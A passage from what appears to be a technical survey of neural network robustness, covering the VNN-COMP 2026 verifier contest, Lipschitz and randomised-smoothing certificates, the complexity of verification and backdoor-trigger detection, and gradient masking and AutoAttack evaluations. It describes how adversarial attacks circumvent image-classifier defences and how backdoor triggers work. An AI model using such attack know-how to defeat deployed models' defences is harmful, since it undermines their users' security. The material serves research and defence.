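They also tuned on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call clearly problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments at 2/255 with separate images for tuning, every method's results got worse. Published certified accuracies rest on valid proofs about particular test images, but they therefore probably overstate how often the same network could be certified on new ones.

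### VNN-COMP 2026

Even networks trained for verification can take a lot of computation to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks with 10,000 test images each, and 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Sixty instances from this experiment became a benchmark in the main annual contest for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest.

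Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. They then rescaled each benchmark so that its best tool scored 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, covering image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and text filters, among others. These were the top five tools:

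| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The winner settled 94% of all instances. It had also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a new tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

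Three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. When researchers first posed these problems in 2017, some runs took days and others never finished. The networks are small, with 300 units each. The winning tool settled only 38 of the 60 instances from certified training.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, so difficulty depends partly on how the network is written. It replaces stable units with unstable ones, whose inputs can be either positive or negative. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is z, and a verifier can treat the unit as linear. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which has two unstable units. The top two tools still solved all 120 instances, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT 94.

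The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Because computers round their calculations, earlier contests had accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. This meant that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the specification allows inputs up to 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0001, and the nearest error is at 0.10005. One tool could prove that no error exists within the limit, while another could submit 0.10005 as a counterexample and have it accepted.

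Under the 2026 rule, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Because the rule allows no tolerance on inputs, it does not enlarge the perturbation set. Rounding still affects the network's outputs, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

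The contest scrutinises proofs much less than counterexamples. If a tool reports that no counterexample exists, the organisers mark it wrong only if another tool finds one. SobolBox, which looks for errors by sampling and local search, earned points for 204 such reports, although its author describes them as unsound because sampling cannot cover every input. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances on the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This benchmark accounted for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN missed. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which they could find adversarial examples, so if any of ACT's proofs were wrong, the contest would be unlikely to reveal it. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

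The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses the problem by hiding known counterexamples where PGD rarely finds them. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on its 60 instances and α,β-CROWN gave one. A more complete solution would have each tool output a proof that a simple program can check, which Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal.

### Certificates from a bounded slope

Some networks can be certified without a search. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. If the margin is L-Lipschitz and equals m(x) at the original input x, no perturbation smaller than m(x)/L can cause an error.

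In the two-input model, the first layer stretches ℓ2 distances by at most √2, the ReLUs don't stretch them, and adding the two outputs stretches them by at most another √2. The whole model therefore stretches them by at most 2. The margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.25. This radius is exact, because f reaches 2.5 at (1.25, 0). A ball of this radius doesn't cover the earlier box, whose corners lie 1.41 from the centre.

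Brau and colleagues give a more general version for a whole list of scores F that is L-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm, where ℓq is the dual norm and y is the predicted class:

$$\text{certified radius}=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L}$$

For ℓ2, the factor is √2, which allows for the predicted class's score falling while another rises. That can't happen in the example because the correct class's score is constant, so the general formula gives only 0.88 there.

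Multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a far worse estimate than it does in this example, because the input that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next stretches most. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to produce large margins. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, are the natural choice for these layers, but training them has been slow.

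In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to update the matrices while keeping them orthogonal. They also proved that, if an image's edges wrap around, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels, which take almost no computation. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million.

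### Randomised smoothing

Lipschitz networks need special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate from any classifier by changing how one uses it. Their method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

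Here f is the original classifier and g is the smoothed one. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under the noise, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If we know only p_A, the runner-up could have all the remaining probability, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

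Among all original classifiers that give the top class a probability of 0.9 under noise, the proof finds the one most vulnerable to attack. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move. Moving the input a distance r towards that boundary reduces the probability to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, the probability is 0.75 at r = 0.3 and one half at r = 0.64, where the majority vote could change. Since f could be this classifier, no larger radius would be valid without more information about f.

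The exact value of p_A is unknown for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. If 90% of the copies get the same label, allowing for sampling error reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.63. With only 1,000 copies, the radius drops to about 0.55.

Certifying a large radius takes many more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, one can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius without changing σ would take more than 500 trillion copies. Raising σ increases the radius without requiring more copies, but noisier images are harder to classify, so accuracy falls.

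A given ℓ2 radius covers a smaller ℓ∞ budget when the input has more values. A perturbation that changes each of d values by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d. A radius of 0.64 translates to about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 but to less than half of 1/255 on a standard ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values. To cover 8/255 on such a photograph, R would have to be about 12. Even with unanimous votes from 100,000 copies, σ would then have to exceed 3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

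### The highest certified accuracies

The following figures are among the best for certificates that don't rely on sampling. "Clean" is the 2026 network's accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Images and budget | Certified, 2025 | Certified, 2026 | Clean, 2026 | Source for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 64.4% | 66.0% | 83.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 57.2% | Ladner and colleagues |
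| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 27.7% | 30.7% | 39.8% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | – | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

The ℓ∞ figures for 2025 come from CTBench, a comparison of certified training methods, and the ℓ2 figures from BRONet, another Lipschitz network. Both CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ2 row were also trained on synthetic images.

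At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, progress has almost stopped. A well-tuned network trained with plain interval bounds reached 35.0% certified accuracy in 2021, half a percentage point below the 2026 figure. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than this under attack, but their accuracy isn't proven to hold against every perturbation within the budget.

The ℓ2 figures are higher partly because the budget is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of size 36/255 changes each value by about two thirds of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. An attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but the budget is still much tighter than 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. On ImageNet, larger networks have clearly helped. LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and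 colleagues' comparison.

Smoothing still does much better on ImageNet, if one accepts a small chance of error and the extra computation for sampling. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing image-generation model to remove the added noise from each copy before classifying it. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, more than three times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

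## How hard the formal problems are

Complete verifiers can take exponential time, and attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that better algorithms will remove both problems. These reasons depend mainly on where "there is" and "for every" appear in the question.

### Questions sorted by their quantifiers

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that have efficient algorithms. Larger classes allow quantifiers in front of a condition that a computer can check efficiently:

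| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | ∃ | Is there an adversarial example within the budget? |
| co-NP | ∀ | Is the prediction the same for every allowed perturbation? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | ∃∀ | Are there parameters for which the prediction is the same for every allowed perturbation? |
| Π₂ᵖ | ∀∃ | Does every input have an adversarial example? |

Each further alternation gives a higher level, and together the levels form the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems that are not in the levels below it, but nobody has proved even that P differs from NP.

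3-SAT is the standard problem in NP. Given a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Checking an assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

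Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi proved that the special case of attacking one input within a norm ball is also NP-complete. Membership in NP is easy to show, because one can check a supposed adversarial example by running the network on it and measuring its distance from the original. This argument assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as digital images do.

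The other half of the proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a simple construction. Each variable a becomes an input z_a, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Let clip(t) be t cut off at 0 and 1, which takes two ReLUs. The network computes a truth value α for each variable and its negation, adds up the values in each clause C, and then adds up the clauses:

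$$\alpha_a=\mathrm{clip}(2z_a-1),\qquad \alpha_{\neg a}=\mathrm{clip}(1-2z_a),\qquad M(z)=\sum_{C}\mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{\lambda\in C}\alpha_\lambda\Big)$$

For the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c", it gives these values:

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | M | Clauses satisfied after rounding the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
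| (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When every input is 0 or 1, M equals the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding never lowers M, so an attacker gains nothing by using fractional values.

To make this a classifier, let M be the score of one class and let the other class always score m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. As in Marro and Lombardi's proof, every value of the original input is ½ and the ℓ∞ budget is ½, so the attacker can reach every assignment. The constant class wins at the original input. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, M equals m there and the prediction changes. If none does, M is at most m − 1 everywhere and the prediction never changes. An efficient attack that found an adversarial example whenever one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. The network needs only about 1,200 units for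 100 variables and 400 clauses.

Certification is the complement of finding an adversarial example, so it is co-NP-complete. One input is enough to show that a network is not robust, but nobody knows a general way to write short proofs of robustness. If NP does not equal co-NP, some robust networks have no short proof of any kind, and the checkable proofs that the organisers of VNN-COMP want from verifiers would have to be very long for those networks.

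### Choosing robust parameters

Marro and Lombardi also proved that a version of the defender's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above the attacker's. Given an input x, a budget ε, a ReLU network and a rule for which parameters are allowed, it asks whether

$$\exists\,\theta\ \text{allowed}:\quad \forall x'\ \text{with}\ \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon:\quad f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

The printed theorem contains the condition "if θ is allowed, then the prediction is constant", which is true of any θ that is not allowed, whatever the prediction. The proof uses the intended condition, "θ is allowed and the prediction is constant".

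The proof starts from a formula with two groups of variables. The defender sets one group, which becomes the network's parameters, and the attacker sets the other, which becomes its inputs. The attacker wins by satisfying the formula. Suppose the defender controls u and the attacker controls v. If the clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", the defender can win by setting u to false, because no value of v then satisfies both. If the only clause is "u or v", the attacker can always win by setting v to true.

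This problem is much narrower than the one people face when training robust models, because it concerns robustness at a single input and does not require the model to be accurate. If all the weights of an ordinary network could be chosen freely, setting them to zero would solve it, because the prediction would never change. The difficulty comes from the restriction on the parameters, each of which must be 0 or 1 in the proof. The theorem does not cover the fuller problem that Marro (2022) states in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, which is to find parameters that keep the average loss below a threshold and the prediction constant around every genuine input.

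Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps to explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. The case for this is weak, because the attack problem is itself NP-complete, yet PGD typically needed only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. The attacker's complexity class is thus a poor guide to practice, and the defender's is unlikely to be a better one. Marro and Lombardi also mention simpler reasons, for example that the attacker can study the finished defence and needs to beat it on only one input at a time.

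The asymmetry can also be reversed, so that the attacker has the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if its prediction can change within ε. Suppose a model with one input has its boundary at 0 and ε is 1. An attacker who starts at 0.6 with a budget of 1 can get no further than −0.4, which is flagged because the boundary is less than 1 away. With a budget of 2, the attacker can reach −1.4, which is misclassified but not flagged. In general, the attacker must find a misclassified point whose whole ε-ball has the same prediction. Whether such a point exists is an ∃∀ question, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for attackers whose budget exceeds ε.

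To get this guarantee, the defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input and handle flagged inputs that nobody attacked, such as 0.6 itself. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with exact and approximate attacks took about 45,000 core-hours, although no network had more than about 80,000 parameters. Counter-Attack can use an approximate attack instead, but then the absence of a flag no longer guarantees robustness.

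### One schema for many security questions

Wurm places such questions in a common form:

$$(\exists\ \text{or}\ \forall)\ p\quad(\exists\ \text{or}\ \forall)\ x:\quad N_p\ \text{meets a given condition at}\ x$$

Here x is an input from a given set, p is an alteration such as a perturbation or a fault in the weights, and N_p is the network after that alteration. The condition is linear in the network's values, for example that one class scores higher than another.

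If p acts on the input, the quantifiers alone give an upper limit on the difficulty. Every ReLU amounts to a few linear conditions, so a formula about as long as the network can describe the whole of it. A theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 then places a question with k alternating blocks of quantifiers no higher than level k of the hierarchy. Showing that a problem is as hard as its level allows takes a separate proof, which is still missing for some problems:

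| Question about a ReLU network | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can some input produce an unsafe output? | ∃x | NP-complete |
| Is the output safe for every input? | ∀x | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger from a finite alphabet force one class? | ∃p ∀x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does every input have an adversarial example? | ∀x ∃p | in Π₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| Can some fault in the weights produce an unsafe output? | ∃p ∃x | ∃ℝ-complete |
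| Is the output safe under every such fault? | ∀p ∀x | ∀ℝ-complete |

Questions that look unrelated can have the same form. For example, a regulator may require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Checking this is co-NP-complete, as is certifying robustness, and existing verifiers can do it once someone has translated the property into a form they accept.

The third row concerns backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, which makes the model output a class the attacker chose. Wurm asks whether some pattern in a given region makes the model output that class whatever the rest of the input contains. The hardness proof reuses the clause-counting network, with the patch covering some of the variables.

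Detecting backdoors in this sense is therefore harder than certifying robustness, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Under the same assumption, a scanner cannot replace the search over triggers with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier and still be correct for every network. The definition also includes harmless cases, because if the region covers a whole handwritten digit, a picture of a 3 counts as a trigger for the class 3.

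The finite alphabet matters to the proof because at z_a = ½ both a and "not a" have a truth value of zero, so a search over real numbers can choose neither. For example, every assignment satisfies the single clause "u or not u or u". With u restricted to 0 and 1, M is always 1 and there is no trigger, but M falls to 0 at u = ½ and the search reports a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may be why gradient-based scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The only evidence so far is a formula built for the purpose. It is not known whether the real-valued problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

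### Uncertain weights and random noise

Memory errors and analog chips can change a network's weights. Verifying a network against such changes is a different kind of problem, because the weights are now unknowns and they multiply each other. If the input is 1 and passes through two weights θ₁ and θ₂ in a row, the output is θ₁θ₂, and requiring an output of 1 forces θ₂ to equal 1/θ₁. Networks can also easily encode sums, and equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1 are enough to encode any system of polynomial equations. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a real solution. It includes NP and may be larger.

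Wurm proved that finding a harmful fault is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs. When the weights are known, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming solves the usual verification problems in polynomial time. Finding a fault remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the range of each weight shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of the network's size. The proof needs some weights to appear in two places, as they do in a convolution, and the case in which each weight appears only once is open. A verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming therefore cannot simply add the weights to its variables. No reformulation of polynomial size would work either, unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

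Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that no complete verifier is fast on average for every network after slight random changes to the weights, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This holds even though the verifier sees the changed weights. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming can be exponentially slow in the worst case, but it is fast on average after a slight random change to any instance. Noise might have been expected to help verification too, because hard instances could depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which noise would destroy.

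One unsatisfied clause changes the output of a clause-counting network only slightly, so noise in thousands of weights could hide it. Soltanalian's proof therefore starts from formulas in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these two cases apart is also NP-hard.

The network has only one hidden layer, and its weights lie between −1 and 1. With m clauses, its highest output is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most 0.3m in the other case. A threshold halfway between these values is about 0.017m from each. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03% for 64 clauses.

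### Small networks and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Verification can be hard even for narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that deciding whether an unsafe input exists stays NP-complete with four inputs and at most four units per layer, if the number of layers can grow. If such a network runs repeatedly on its own output with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether it will reach an unsafe state.

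Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied networks with few layers and few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer divides the input space into regions and is linear on each of them. For fixed d and ℓ, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). A brute-force verifier can check each region in turn. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions for two inputs and about 19 trillion for ten.

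An algorithm better than brute force might take time such as 2ᵈn³, where the power of n does not grow with the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard, which rules out such an algorithm under a standard assumption. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow at least as fast as n to some constant multiple of d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, so brute force is essentially optimal.

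This hypothesis said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than 0, where n is now the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For m clauses, each of a fixed maximum length, it is

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

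For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed positive multiple of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and both companies published machine-checked proofs.

Froese and colleagues' lower bounds on running time are therefore no longer supported. They follow validly from the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is false, so brute force may or may not be close to optimal. The NP-hardness and W-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, although W-hardness rules out fast algorithms only under a separate assumption. The hypothesis used to be an argument for that assumption, but its refutation does not make the assumption false. P versus NP also remains open, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

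The new algorithm does not directly give a faster verifier. To use it, a verifier would have to turn networks into formulas, the reverse of what the hardness proofs do. That is possible, but the formula would need variables for the bits of every calculation in the network. Splitting on k unstable units takes at most 2ᵏ cases, which may well be fewer than the new algorithm would need for such a long formula.

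The new algorithm is also useless at any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT solvers use.

### Worst cases and trained networks

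The networks in these proofs were constructed to encode formulas rather than trained on data. NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm handles every network, unless P equals NP. It does not show that trained networks are among the hard ones, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no such claim. Worst-case theory also does not predict which VNN-COMP benchmarks are easy for verifiers.

NP-hardness also gives a deployed model no protection, because an attacker needs only one adversarial example that works. Security based on computation would require most attacks to be hard, as in cryptography. Marro and Lombardi cite work by Garg and colleagues that achieves this by requiring inputs to carry a cryptographic signature that an attacker with limited computing power cannot forge.

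Incomplete verifiers can avoid exponential running times, but they cannot guarantee accuracy on every network. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, every efficient relaxation is therefore arbitrarily loose on some networks.

The person training a network can use certified training or Lipschitz layers to make the relaxation tight, but this reduces accuracy.

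## Measuring robustness with one-sided bounds

Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network, but researchers can bound it from both sides. For each test image i, define three numbers, each of which is 0 or 1:

- cᵢ is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and a verifier has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.
- rᵢ is 1 if the model is correct under every allowed perturbation.
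- aᵢ is 1 if the model is correct on the image and on every perturbed version that a given attack produced.

A valid proof implies that rᵢ is 1, so cᵢ ≤ rᵢ. If rᵢ is 1, no attack can succeed, so rᵢ ≤ aᵢ. Averaging over N images gives

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_i}_{\text{certified accuracy}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i}_{\text{robust accuracy}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i}_{\text{accuracy under attack}}$$

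A failed attack leaves aᵢ at 1 whether rᵢ is 0 or 1, so it proves nothing.

Evaluators can tighten both bounds by combining the results of several methods on each image. Suppose two attacks each leave a model correct on six of ten images, but only four of those images withstand both attacks. Either attack alone gives an upper bound of 60% on robust accuracy, and together they lower it to 40%. If a verifier also proves that the model is robust on three of those four images, the robust accuracy is either 30% or 40%, depending on the one undecided image.

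Lower bounds also depend on the verification method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with interval bounds and checked it at 8/255 with three verifiers. Interval bounds certified 26.7% of test images, CROWN 17.3% and another linear relaxation 8.6%, although interval bounds are usually the loosest of the three. All three figures are valid lower bounds, so the network's true robust accuracy is at least 26.7%.

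An attack with too small a budget still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, because robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, but an attack that exceeds the budget gives no valid bound.

### Gradient masking

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues state informally that, for any attack, one can build a non-robust defence that stops it. One way is to round the logits of an undefended network very finely. The predictions hardly change, so nearly all the adversarial examples remain. But the rounded function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero there and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can still find the adversarial examples by estimating slopes from outputs at points further apart.

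Gradient masking leaves the lowest margin within the budget unchanged but stops the solver from finding it. Accuracy under attack therefore rises, although robust accuracy does not change.

Masking can also happen by accident. Suppose the correct class in a two-class model leads by 2 logits, where the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the lead is −0.12. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the lead becomes 200 and the slope becomes about −10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

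Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences break gradients and found a remedy for each:

| Problem | Remedy for the attacker |
|---|---|
| The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Run the real defence forwards, but use a smooth approximation of that step to compute gradients |
| The defence is random, so one gradient is a poor guide | Use expectation over transformations |
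| The defence is a very long chain of computations, so gradients vanish or explode | Change variables to avoid differentiating through the chain |

They then examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on broken gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models used in the original papers. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the tests did not disprove the claims made for them.

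Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, most of which are violations of inequalities that exact solvers would satisfy. An attacker who knows the model can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one. Increasing the attack budget should never increase robust accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the model can assign to only one class. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, is then at most 10%, so an attack that leaves it above that has failed. Passing these checks does not show that a solver is good.

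By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence nearly always tested it with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with known techniques. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

In some of the original tests, both the objective and the solver were flawed. One defence had a separate detector for each class, predicted the class with the highest detector score, and rejected inputs whose scores were all low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. A perturbation can raise that score and the correct class's score equally, leaving the prediction unchanged, so even a perfect solver could have missed adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised each wrong class's lead over the correct class in turn, and robust accuracy fell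 from 55% to 37%.

Weak attacks also made training less effective, as the fast gradient sign method had done. Several defences that added a new component to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### AutoAttack

Since many evaluations failed because of poorly chosen settings, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed the settings in advance. Their AutoAttack runs four solvers in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

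1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy for 100 steps. Its step size starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same solver with a different loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again for nine wrong classes.
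4. Square Attack is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss avoids the scaling problem. In its basic form, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

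Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that needed much more computation.

These four CIFAR-10 models show why one solver is not enough:

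| | Ordinary adversarial training | Level-set training | Replacement for cross-entropy | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 81.30% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 79.67% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 41.16% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 40.22% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
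| Originally reported | 47.04% | 43.17% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

The third model seems almost invulnerable to APGD-CE, but two other solvers find an adversarial example for every image. Croce and Hein confirmed that the level-set model's logits were too large. Dividing them by a constant made PGD on cross-entropy far more effective.

The fourth model keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output jump erratically. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the model's accuracy more than any of the gradient-based solvers did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They now issue a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks finish.

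A fixed set of solvers can't cover every defence. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attacks completely broke two defences that AutoAttack broke only partially, out of four tested with both. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

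Gradient masking remains a problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work which found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Other work from that year found that defences which clean images with a diffusion model collapse once the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

### What the RobustBench figures establish

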